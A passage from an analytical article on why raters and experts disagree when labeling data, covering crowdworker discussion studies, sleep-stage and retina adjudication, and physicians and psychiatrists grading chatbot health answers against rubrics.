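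The right expert also depends on the text. *MSciNLI* (2024), which covers sentences from scientific papers, distinguished expert from non-expert annotators by their scientific background. A chemist may be better than a semanticist at judging whether one claim about a reaction contradicts another.

*Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) comes closest to testing specialists in meaning. Non-experts' labels agreed with the linguists' labels in its dataset at a kappa of 0.61 to 0.65, which the paper takes as a sign that the task is very specialized. Three annotators with several years of experience in formal semantics and pragmatics also judged 200 utterances. The paper suggests that low agreement among annotators may partly reflect their theoretical beliefs and research specialties. Training in semantics may therefore give people new reasons to disagree, just as knowledge of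 history gives people new reasons to disagree about the fall of Rome.

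## What discussion among raters resolves

Sommerauer and colleagues settled some, but not all, of their disagreements about things like leopards by discussing them. In a discussion, one rater may change another's label by pointing out a missed word, explaining a rule, or talking them out of a correct answer. Discussion resolves a disagreement if the raters end with the same label, whether or not that label is right. Being expert-resolvable is a stricter test because it requires independent judgments, and raters who talk are no longer judging independently.

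Three lay raters who discuss the methotrexate answer could easily agree that it is correct, because people take many tablets every day. If one of them knew about the weekly dose, she could tell the others, but discussion cannot supply a fact that none of them knows.

### Crowdworkers who could answer "irresolvable"

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested discussion with 316 Mechanical Turk workers. In a sarcasm task, workers judged 40 Amazon product reviews on which earlier raters had split three to two. In a relation task, they read 40 sentences and decided whether each stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

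Official guidelines determine the right answers to the relation task, and they are less obvious than they seem. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study that used the same sentences, gives the example of a sentence that mentions Botswana's president. Under the guidelines, it counts as stating that he lived in Botswana, because he holds national office there. A sentence that says only that someone works in a place does not count as stating that they lived there.

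The procedure had four stages that began an hour apart. Workers first labeled ten texts alone and highlighted the words that supported their choice. A program then formed groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two. In the second stage, each worker had to post at least one comment under a pseudonym in a group chat. In the third, each posted at least one more comment and then privately chose a final answer, which could be either label or "irresolvable". They also picked reasons for the disagreement from a list. In the last stage, they saw everyone's final answers and explained why the group had or had not agreed.

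The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group agreed on one of the two labels. Because some workers dropped out, 102 of the 308 groups analyzed were pairs with opposing views. The other 206 were split two against one.

Some disagreements turned out to be slips. One worker reported realizing, after she reread a review, that the whole thing was a joke. Other groups settled a case when someone pointed out a detail in the sentence or went back to the definition of "lived in". Workers on the sarcasm task had no such definition, and some complained about the lack of one.

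Schaekermann and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which disagreements groups resolved. Its coefficients imply that if everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did. A group that otherwise had an even chance of agreeing would have about a 10% chance. Blaming a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence cut the odds to slightly less than a quarter of what they were otherwise. Once the model took these reasons into account, the task made no significant difference, even though workers' first labels were more divided on sarcasm than on the other task (average entropy of 0.85 bits, against 0.61).

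However, the model used the reasons that workers ticked after the discussion. A group that has argued for two rounds without agreeing may call the case subjective for that reason alone. The reasons fit the idea that discussion does little to resolve disagreements caused by differing values and vague definitions, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the outcome.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

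Official answers existed for 25 of the relation sentences, so the researchers could check whether discussion made workers more accurate. They also recruited two smaller groups who did not talk. One group of 24 simply reconsidered their labels, and another of 26 did so after seeing who had agreed and disagreed with them. Only the workers who talked improved significantly on the first-round labels, and they also did significantly better than both smaller groups. Seeing that others disagreed had no detectable effect, although a modest one could have been missed in groups this small.

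The scoring may have overstated the benefit of discussion a little. The researchers left out every label that a worker had changed to "irresolvable", so workers could drop their hardest sentences from the score. That would help explain an improvement over the labels from the first round, when workers didn't have that option.

The researchers then looked only at resolved cases with official answers and asked what predicted whether the group's label was right. One reason on the list was that someone with more experience or expertise might see something in the text that the worker did not. The more members of a group ticked this reason, the more often their consensus was wrong. The same reason had not been a useful predictor of whether groups reached a consensus, so workers who thought the question was beyond them seem to have agreed about as readily as anyone else.

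Consensus among raters doesn't show that their answer is correct. If none of them understands a rule, they can still convince one another with guesses, and a requester who sees only the final labels will count the case as settled.

By contrast, groups that blamed missing context were more often right when they agreed, probably because the instructions told workers not to fill gaps in a sentence with guesses. Once a group noticed that a sentence didn't give enough information, it could safely answer that the sentence did not state the relation.

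The evidence on expertise is thin. It comes from at most 25 sentences, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a 7% reduction in the odds of being right to a more than 2,000-fold reduction. The researchers also chose the model's variables by how well they fitted the data, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. The finding would need to be replicated before anyone used workers' own doubts to decide what to send to an expert.

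Drapeau and colleagues had already seen arguments mislead people. Some workers in their system wrote down the reason for their answer. A later worker who disagreed would read that reason, without talking to the person who wrote it, and could then switch answers. In an early prototype, bad arguments drew almost as many workers away from right answers as good arguments drew away from wrong ones.

Drapeau and colleagues improved this by selecting workers whose explanations on practice questions scored high on a formula for reading difficulty. With arguments from these workers, individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78%. The complete system reached 84%, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote at the same cost. Reading difficulty is an odd measure of good judgment and may partly select for effort, but the result suggests that the benefit of an argument depends on who writes and reads it.

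Letting workers reply to one another also seems to help. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) had workers argue in real time over several turns. They report that this raised individual accuracy on a relation task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier argumentation systems.

### Persuasion or giving in

Workers may also agree because they don't want to hold out against the others. Schaekermann and colleagues tried to prevent this with pseudonyms, private final answers and the "irresolvable" option. But they also offered each worker a $0.50 bonus for every case in which the whole group chose the correct answer, compared with $1 for a full stage of work. A worker who alone was right would earn no bonus, so the bonus rewarded agreement as well as accuracy. Few cases had an expert answer, and the researchers ultimately paid the bonus to every group that had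 agreed on one of the two labels.

To check whether raters tended to go along with the majority, the researchers examined 136 groups in which two raters had initially agreed on a label and the third had chosen another. The majority's original label won about as often as it did not, a difference well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.44). The published statistic implies that the majority won in either 63 or 73 groups. The researchers conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink.

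This test can't support that conclusion by itself, because the cases in which the majority "did not win" include groups that stayed split. If the majority had won in 68 groups and the other 68 had never agreed, the test would have shown no sign of groupthink, even though no lone dissenter had persuaded anyone. It would be more informative to compare how often a lone worker who was right persuaded the other two with how often one who was wrong did.

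Other results from the study count more heavily against conformity. The odds of resolving a case were about half as high in groups split two against one as in pairs. If dissenters gave in under pressure, they should yield more readily to two opponents than to one. However, a group of three also needs one more person to settle on the same label, which could explain the difference.

The gain in accuracy is better evidence that workers did more than give in to the majority. In Drapeau and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote on this kind of sentence was right 58% of the time, no more often than an individual worker. If the same was true in the 2018 study, giving in to the majority would not have made workers more accurate on average.

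Some groups may also agree because one talkative member sways the others. Groups whose members wrote very unequal amounts resolved more cases than balanced groups. But when the unequal groups agreed, they were also right more often, perhaps because the member who understood the guidelines had the most to explain.

### Sleep technologists on the same recording

Experts may feel the same pressure. To score a sleep study, a technologist divides a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows. The technologist then labels each window as awake, REM sleep, or one of three stages of non-REM sleep.

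In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified technologists independently label 1,920 windows. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the windows, then met in person to discuss 30 of those with no time limit. They could declare a window irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous verdict on all 30.

Each pair of technologists had agreed about equally well across the full set of windows, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.71. But the kappas between each technologist's original labels for the 30 windows and the final verdicts were 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02, which means the third technologist's labels matched the verdicts only about as well as chance would. Nothing in the full set of labels suggests that this person was less skilled. The other two may have had better arguments on these windows or been more forceful.

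Pressure to conform to the majority can't be the whole explanation, because the kappa between the verdicts and the majority's original labels was only 0.54. Since every discussion ended unanimously, a verdict against the majority meant that two technologists had abandoned a label they shared. Either deference to a respected colleague or a good argument could explain this.

When Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues watched technologists confer, they noticed jokes about panel members' grading styles and deference to the most dominant speakers and those who seemed most expert (*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, 2019). A video conference had similar problems. For their main study, they therefore hid the experts' identities and backgrounds and moved the discussion to written comments.

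That study used adjudication, in which experts review one another's labels and reasons to reach a final label. Its 36 technologists worked in 12 panels of three. Each panel scored one person's night, for a total of 10,349 windows. Three of the people were healthy, three had Parkinson's disease, three had Alzheimer's disease and three had sleep apnea.

After labeling everything independently, the members of a panel took turns reviewing the disputed windows. Each reviewer saw the others' current labels, chose a label again, and cited at least one of 36 rules from the standard scoring manual. The reviewer also had to say whether the features named in that rule were present in the recording.

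The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 windows (44%). After three rounds, 1,667 of these (37%) were still unresolved. Adjudication raised the share of all windows with a unanimous label from 56% to 84%.

The 37% may overstate how many disagreements would remain after a longer discussion, because each expert reviewed the disputed windows only once. The first reviewer in a panel saw the others' labels before anyone had written reasons, and could not answer the arguments that came later. The contrast with the 30 unanimous verdicts could therefore reflect either less social pressure or less discussion.

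The researchers modeled which disagreements persisted. The table shows the main statistically significant coefficients as changes in odds. For example, a multiplier of 2.3 raises a disagreement's chance of staying unresolved from 50% to 70%.

| Difference within the panel, or type of recording | Odds of staying unresolved multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Only some experts cited slow brain waves | 167 |
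| Only some cited low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity | 8.7 |
| Only some cited an arousal (a brief shift toward waking) | 6.6 |
| Only some cited alpha rhythm | 5.3 |
| Only some cited a major body movement | 0.06 |
| Only some had switched on a frequency filter | 2.3 |
| Members had different levels of work experience | 1.8 |
| Members came from different places | 1.6 |
| Members held different credentials | 0.39 |
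| Patient had Parkinson's disease, compared with healthy patients | 2.5 |
| Patient had sleep apnea, compared with healthy patients | 0.55 |

Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that experts' disagreement about specific features best explains why some cases stay unresolved. But the largest number in the table is partly circular. Slow waves define the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, so an expert who chooses that stage has to cite a rule that mentions them, while a colleague who chooses a lighter stage usually cites another rule. If they never agree on the stage, they will give different reasons because they chose different labels.

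The results for factors that describe a whole panel or patient also rest on less data than the thousands of windows might suggest. Each patient had one panel, so the figure for Parkinson's disease compares three panels with three others, and a quirk of any one panel could affect it.

The frequency filter is easier to interpret. It changes how brain waves look on the screen, so experts with different settings saw different pictures of the same data. In the in-person session, some disputes ended as soon as someone adjusted the display. Those disputes came from differences in the display rather than in how the technologists judged the patient's sleep.

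Whether raters exchange reasons may matter more than whether they cite rules from a list. In *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) describe a pilot with six panels. Agreement rose from about 66% to 83% in the three panels that explained themselves freely, and from about 63% to 86% in the three that cited rules. But the panels that cited rules scored only patients with Parkinson's disease, while the others scored only healthy people, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of who was being scored.

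None of these sleep studies can show whether the final labels were more accurate. The experts in the main study said they trusted the adjudicated labels more than their own first attempts. Adjudication also significantly reduced the share of sleep labeled as REM, by as much as 7.5 percentage points for one patient. Doctors use that share in diagnosis, so the change could affect treatment. But the researchers had no independent measure of the patients' true sleep stages to check the labels against.

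### Retina specialists and the rules they refined

Discussion can also resolve a disagreement by changing the rule. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina from people screened for diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs on a five-point scale, from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

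In their first grades, the specialists individually identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease in this consensus. A majority vote of the three identified 88.1%. Almost none of their first grades were false alarms, so discussion mostly added cases that the majority vote had missed because at least two of the three had initially graded the disease as milder or absent.

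Some of the corrections concerned plain facts about the image. A separate group of three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the consensus on 193 of them. A specialist reviewed these disagreements and attributed 36% to microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) that the ophthalmologists had missed and another 20% to artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease. When one rater points out a speck of dust, the others can check the image for themselves.

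Other corrections depended on definitions. The specialists found that the standard scale had no clear boundary between moderate and severe disease. Once they agreed on more precise boundaries, many of their disagreements disappeared. A different panel might have agreed just as unanimously on different boundaries, so these cases may not have been expert-resolvable under the original scale, even though discussion resolved them. The specialists also said they had graded more precisely than doctors normally do.

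Calling the 11.9% "missed" assumes that the consensus was right, and Krause and colleagues had no later diagnosis to confirm it. Their indirect evidence comes from a program they trained to detect the disease, which they scored on how reliably it ranked diseased images above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect. Sharper images raised its score for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged against the consensus, but by only about 1% when judged against the majority vote. If the consensus had reflected only the specialists' influence on one another, finer detail in the images should not have helped so much. However, they had also used consensus grades to adjust the program's settings, which may have helped it match that standard.

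### Different remedies for doubt and disagreement

Discussion is expensive, and it may not help if raters lack information. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) propose first measuring two kinds of uncertainty, then treating each differently. They asked crowdworkers to rate items with a range instead of a single point. Wide ranges suggest that individual raters are unsure, like the doctors who can't make a diagnosis. Chen and Zhang call this ambiguity. Ranges in different parts of the scale suggest that raters disagree. Wide ranges are more likely to overlap by chance, so the measure of disagreement corrects for their width.

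Chen and Zhang tested context as a remedy for ambiguity and discussion as a remedy for disagreement. Workers rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. To provide context, Chen and Zhang added a sentence that used each word, or the comment that the Wikipedia user was replying to. To test discussion, they had small groups of workers talk about their ratings and write guidelines to prevent similar disagreements. New raters then judged the items with the context or the guidelines.

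| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Context: fall in ambiguity on the most ambiguous tenth | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Guidelines: fall in disagreement on the most disputed tenth | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Only context significantly reduced ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and only the guidelines significantly reduced disagreement on the most disputed ones. This gives some support for matching the remedy to the problem, though each group contained only five of the 50 items. Extreme items also tend to look less extreme when measured again, but that would have happened under either remedy.

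Across all 50 items, the benefits were smaller. Context still reduced ambiguity. Disagreement rose by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for toxicity, but neither increase met the researchers' standard for significance. The guidelines had no significant effect on either measure. In a simulation, Chen and Zhang applied context to the most ambiguous tenth of items and guidelines to the most disputed tenth of the rest. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

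The guidelines also show how a group can end a disagreement without discovering anything. One classed statements about policies rather than people as not toxic, and another classed opposites such as "light" and "dark" as similar. Raters who follow such a rule will agree more, but the reverse rule could produce just as much agreement. Chen and Zhang made this point to participants in a practice exercise about which of two circular objects is bigger. Participants could write a guideline to compare only the circles or one to choose the object that takes up more space, and either would be valid.

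On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but made individual raters significantly less sure. Chen and Zhang suspect that the guidelines drew raters' attention to meanings and connections they had not considered. Some of the earlier disagreement may have come from people who were confident because they had thought of only one reading, like the workers who pictured either a lawsuit or a briefcase.

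## Experts judging long AI answers

The groups in Chen and Zhang's study wrote guidelines after they disagreed. AI developers who pay experts to grade long answers often write the rules first, as a rubric, which is a list of criteria a good answer should meet, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". Two doctors grading without a rubric may agree about every sentence of a four-paragraph answer and still give it different marks, because one cares more about a missing warning and the other about clear wording. Doctors using a rubric grade one criterion at a time, but they can still disagree about whether the answer meets it.

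### Physicians grading against a rubric

HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing chatbots. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. Physicians also graded chatbot answers on 34 shared criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed those grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

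In this data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one chatbot answer with one criterion, which the physicians marked as met or not met. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would agree on 65% of cases by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.36.

HealthBench's creators suggested many causes, from vague criteria to differences in specialty, tolerance of risk and communication style. To estimate how much some of these matter, Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition. They scored each judgment as 1 for met and 0 for not met, and treated it as a sum:

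grade = average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect is how much more lenient one physician is than the others. The criterion effect is how much easier one criterion is to meet. The residual is whatever those two leave unexplained. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total:

0.0043 + 0.0286 + 0.1477 ≈ 0.181

Physicians account for 2.4% of the variance, criteria for 15.8% and the residual for 81.8%. A physician who is one standard deviation more lenient than average marks about 7 percentage points more cases as met, while a criterion that is one standard deviation easier than average is marked as met about 17 points more often. Differences in physicians' strictness cause little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

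The paper treats the whole residual as noise in the physicians' judgment, which goes too far. Even if all physicians agreed on every case, some answers would meet a criterion that others failed, and that variation would end up in the residual because the model has no term for the answer itself. The published figures allow a rough correction. Two grades that differ have a variance of 0.5, and two that match have none, so disagreement on about 22% of cases implies a variance within cases of about 0.11, or 61% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 59% for physicians' disagreements over particular cases. The rest of the residual, 23% of the total variance, comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

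Borgohain and Mariathas also asked what predicts whether physicians disagree, as distinct from what predicts their grades. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. They found no sign that physicians were more or less likely to disagree when grading cases in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded.

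### An unsettled question and an unsettled grade

Separately, physicians had tagged some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases from 711 conversations.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
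| Only the medicine itself is unsettled | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Unsettled medical knowledge multiplied them by 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so it could still modestly raise or lower the odds.

Physicians disagree no more when medicine has no firm answer. They were grading a chatbot's answer, which is a different task from answering the patient. Suppose a user asks whether a treatment works, and the trials conflict. Two physicians who would prescribe differently can both see that the chatbot told the user about the conflict, and both mark "explains that the evidence is mixed" as met.

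Conversely, experts can disagree about a grade even when the underlying question has a definite answer. For example, a parent asks how much of a fever medicine to give a child, without mentioning the child's weight. The pharmacology is well established, so weighing the child would settle the dose. The chatbot gives a dose per kilogram and suggests checking the label. One physician decides that this meets the criterion "obtains the information needed for a safe dose", since the parent now knows that weight matters. Another insists that the chatbot should have asked for the weight.

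So anyone using the terms "expert-resolvable" and "expert-divided" needs to say which task they apply to. Experts may disagree about whether a treatment works but agree completely about whether an answer describes that dispute fairly.

The tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They predict individual cases poorly, because physicians agreed on 72% of cases even when information was missing. Even so, if filling the gaps lowered the disagreement rate from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disagreements in the tagged cases would disappear, or nearly a third.

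This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the disagreement, but the criteria may have caused some of it. Conversations that lack information give the chatbot a reason to ask questions, and across HealthBench, physicians disagreed most about criteria for seeking context (30.0% of cases). Borgohain and Mariathas report no adjustment for this. However, a second set of tags showed a difference in the same direction as the first, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases where the conversation gave too little context and 25.8% where it gave enough.

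The number of graders is a bigger limitation. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements are one vote against one, and we can't tell whether one physician slipped or the profession is divided. No physician graded the same case twice, either. By the earlier formula for two experts, disagreement on 22.5% of cases would imply that about 45% were evenly divided and the rest settled. HealthBench also has no lay grades for these cases, so nobody can use it to estimate how many lay disputes a physician would settle.

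### Psychiatrists with different standards

Personal standards mattered much more in a study of mental-health answers. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected an answer to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and comparing practice ratings. They then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

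The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between answers rather than differences between raters and random error. By one common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The psychiatrists' scores ranged from 0.295 on active listening down to 0.087 on boundaries, which covers how clearly the chatbot states its limits. Averaging the three ratings raised the scores, but no factor exceeded 0.56.

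On boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, worse than chance. This seems to be because one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave nearly every answer a 2, regardless of how Rater A scored it. In Jafari and colleagues' counts, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 96% of those Rater A scored 4 and 89% of the rest. They instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low.

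Alpha treats raters as interchangeable, so it counts a constant gap between two raters' scores as a disagreement about every answer. If one psychiatrist always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they never ranked any two answers differently.

Interviews after the ratings explain the gap. Rater C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if an answer wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues trace such differences to three clinical philosophies. Rater A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?" Rater B cared most about whether an answer would lead the user to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot has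 no access to.

The ratings fit these accounts fairly well. Rater A was the most generous overall, averaging 4.19, compared with 3.76 for Rater B and 3.64 for Rater C. A and C differed by 1.69 points on boundaries. But only one rater represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of a philosophy from one person's strictness. Jafari and colleagues also searched the interviews for explanations of gaps they had already found.

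Their claim that Rater C was consistent is hard to check. They say C judged the answers both less helpful and more harmful than the other raters did, because C gave the highest scores for harm (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood). This requires a 5 to mean the most harm, but their description of the method says that 5 was the best score on every factor. If so, C considered the answers less harmful than the other two raters did.

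The psychiatrists disagreed more over answers about suicidal thoughts, where their ratings lay an average of 0.598 points from the mean, than over answers about ADHD, where the average was 0.461. Jafari and colleagues conclude that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest, although it was slightly greater for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) than for those about suicidal thoughts. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is less than a tenth of the gap between Raters A and C on boundaries.

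Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help the psychiatrists agree, since one of them would have to give up a defensible view. They may be right that the views wouldn't change, but the scale could have specified whether an answer must say "I am an AI". All three psychiatrists would then probably have given the same grade on that criterion, even if Rater A thought it unnecessary, and their dispute would have been about whether to include it.

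### Judging everything at once

Experts have more to weigh when they choose between whole answers, as they did in the comparisons of chatbots. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) took an early look at why experts differ. They hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields. The questions came from Reddit forums, mostly one where people ask for simple explanations. Each expert compared 20 pairs of answers in their field, some by people and some by GPT-3, and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice. The experts said each question took them 15 to 30 minutes.

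Four fields had more than one expert. Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. With 20 pairs per field, these figures are too rough to rank the fields.

Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' written reasons for their choices with 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. One expert preferred an explanation of baldness that covered hormones and the environment to one that relied on a single theory, but pointed out that both had left out genetics. Crowdworkers more often chose an answer because it was short or specific. Both groups named ease of understanding as a deciding factor most often.

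The two groups had judged different answers, and the experts' comments were about three times as long, which gave the experts more room to mention reasons. Still, the reasons show how two experts can agree on every fact and choose different answers, because one may prefer the complete explanation and the other the readable one. Xu and colleagues recommended replacing the single overall judgment with separate judgments of qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

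Experts still often judge answers as a whole in tests of professional work. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced it. Comparisons took them more than an hour on average, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time.

### When narrower questions raise agreement

In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower approach. They took 100 questions from real patients, each with three answers: one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, and each group rated half the answers. Every physician rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. The table shows their agreement, measured with a version of kappa.

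| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that narrow judgments work when the evidence is all in one place. A physician can often check a sentence about a drug against medical knowledge without reading the rest of the answer, but the sentence's relevance depends on the question and the other sentences. A missing warning isn't in any sentence, so raters have to imagine what the answer should have said. When the researchers combined each physician's sentence ratings into one verdict on the answer, the figure for risks fell to 0.27, losing most of its improvement.

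The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks. The study used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess use every label equally often. With three labels, a kappa of 0.90 corresponds to agreement on about 93% of sentences. But the physicians found few errors, and their average sentence-level correctness scores were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. Two raters who each marked a random 97% of sentences as correct would agree 94% of the time. The physicians may therefore have agreed that almost every sentence was correct without agreeing on which ones were wrong. Sentence-level relevance scores varied more, from 0.64 to 0.79, which left more room for disagreement.

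*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used Krippendorff's alpha, which does allow for lopsided labels, and found less agreement on small factual judgments. Pairs of annotators judged answers from AI systems, some of which could look up medical sources. Alpha was 0.93 for which passages an answer had drawn on, 0.74 for completeness, and 0.51 for whether individual statements were factual. The 972 statements were all short, so a narrow question was not enough to produce high agreement.

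Agreement also depends on what experts are asked to judge. In *MATRI* (2026), three maternal health professionals rated 59 chatbot answers, though not all three rated every answer. Their average kappa was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for whether the advice suited local conditions, and 0.14 for the quality of communication.

Experts agree almost perfectly when the criterion already contains the answer. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, such as reading building plans and producing a cost estimate. For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently checked an AI's work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Any two of them agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance. Each criterion stated the expected value, the permitted margin or the required feature, so a grader mainly had to compare the work with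 the list. Singh and colleagues tested only the most heavily weighted criteria, to focus on substantive requirements such as facts and figures.

The yes-or-no format can't explain the MKA experts' high agreement (a kappa of 0.996), because HealthBench's criteria also have two possible grades and its physicians reached a kappa of about 0.36. HealthBench's shared criteria have to fit many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify what these criteria ask for, and about 70% of it was normative, meaning that it called for a judgment about what is appropriate. Criteria that were more normative produced more disagreement within HealthBench, but the wording explained only about 1% of it. The contrast with MKA probably also reflects the difference between checking a spreadsheet and judging advice to a patient.

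Finance shows a similar division between numbers and judgment. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders scored financial models with a detailed rubric, and the correlation between their scores was 0.986. This doesn't prove that they gave the same marks, because one grader could always be stricter. When graders disagreed with the lead expert, it was usually about whether somebody else could check and maintain the model, and rarely about whether the numbers were correct.

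Yes-or-no criteria can also help software reproduce experts' grades. In *RubricsTree* (2026), replacing broad principles with a tree of such criteria raised an automated grader's agreement with clinicians from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. The clinicians could still disagree among themselves, since these figures measure only the software's agreement with them.

### Who writes the criteria

With a detailed rubric, experts do much of their work before grading begins. In MKA, one professional spent three to eight hours on each task, assembling the files, solving the problem and writing the criteria, and a second professional reviewed the result. The 99.8% figure shows that three experts can apply these criteria in the same way, but they might have written different criteria themselves.

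Some evidence suggests that experts would not agree on how to score a long AI answer. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience of grading in business schools each wrote a checklist for an assignment and then graded an AI's answer to it. Their scores differed, but because they used separate checklists, the difference could come from what they looked for or from how strictly they judged it.

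In *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, experts wrote a rubric for each question and another expert reviewed every criterion. The reviewers accepted 93.9% of the criteria. They were judging whether the criteria were clear and valid, so this figure doesn't measure agreement about grades. Accepting a colleague's criterion is also easier than thinking of it independently. A lawyer who approves all ten criteria in a rubric might still think that a missing one is more important.

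Experts may not be able to write down everything they use to make a judgment. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and the reasons for their scores on several examples. Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model imitate each expert by altering selected parts of the model.

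Given only an expert's background and a few scored examples, the model matched the expert's score exactly about 29% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this rate for seven of the nine experts, and by an average of 3.2 percentage points across all nine. Adding their explanations of the examples as well left the average 5.1 points below the original. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also acknowledge that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring, so the stated criteria may have been rationalizations. When some experts rescored proposals about three months later, most of the scores changed, so even a perfect account of their current standards might not fit their earlier scores.

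The model's average match with experts was 36% for technical validity and 33% to 35% for market size and specificity, but 10% or less for competitive advantage, the need for the product and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that the first three can be judged mainly from the proposal's text, while the others require outside knowledge or value judgments. Market size fits this explanation badly, and elsewhere in the paper they list it among the qualities that often need outside knowledge. The 4% match on innovativeness is lower than random guessing would produce even on a ten-point scale, which suggests that the model was consistently too generous or too harsh.

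These results measure how well one model can copy an expert, not how often the nine experts agreed with one another. A fairer test of written criteria would give one expert's list to another expert in the same field and compare their scores, which Lin and colleagues did not do.

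## Whether expert agreement amounts to knowledge

Experts can agree because they have knowledge, share training or follow a convention, and a unanimous vote doesn't show which. Toxicologists who call a mushroom deadly know what it does to the liver. Astrologers who learned from the same manual may read a birth chart the same way without knowing anything about the person's future. Astronomers agree that Pluto isn't a planet because they adopted a definition in 2006 that excludes it.

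Researchers can test whether expert agreement reflects knowledge by asking an expert to judge the same item again months later, comparing the verdict with what eventually happens, or consulting experts who trained elsewhere. Astrologers who judge consistently would pass the first test but fail the second. Outcomes can't test the definition of a planet, because no observation could prove it false.

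### Breast biopsies read twice

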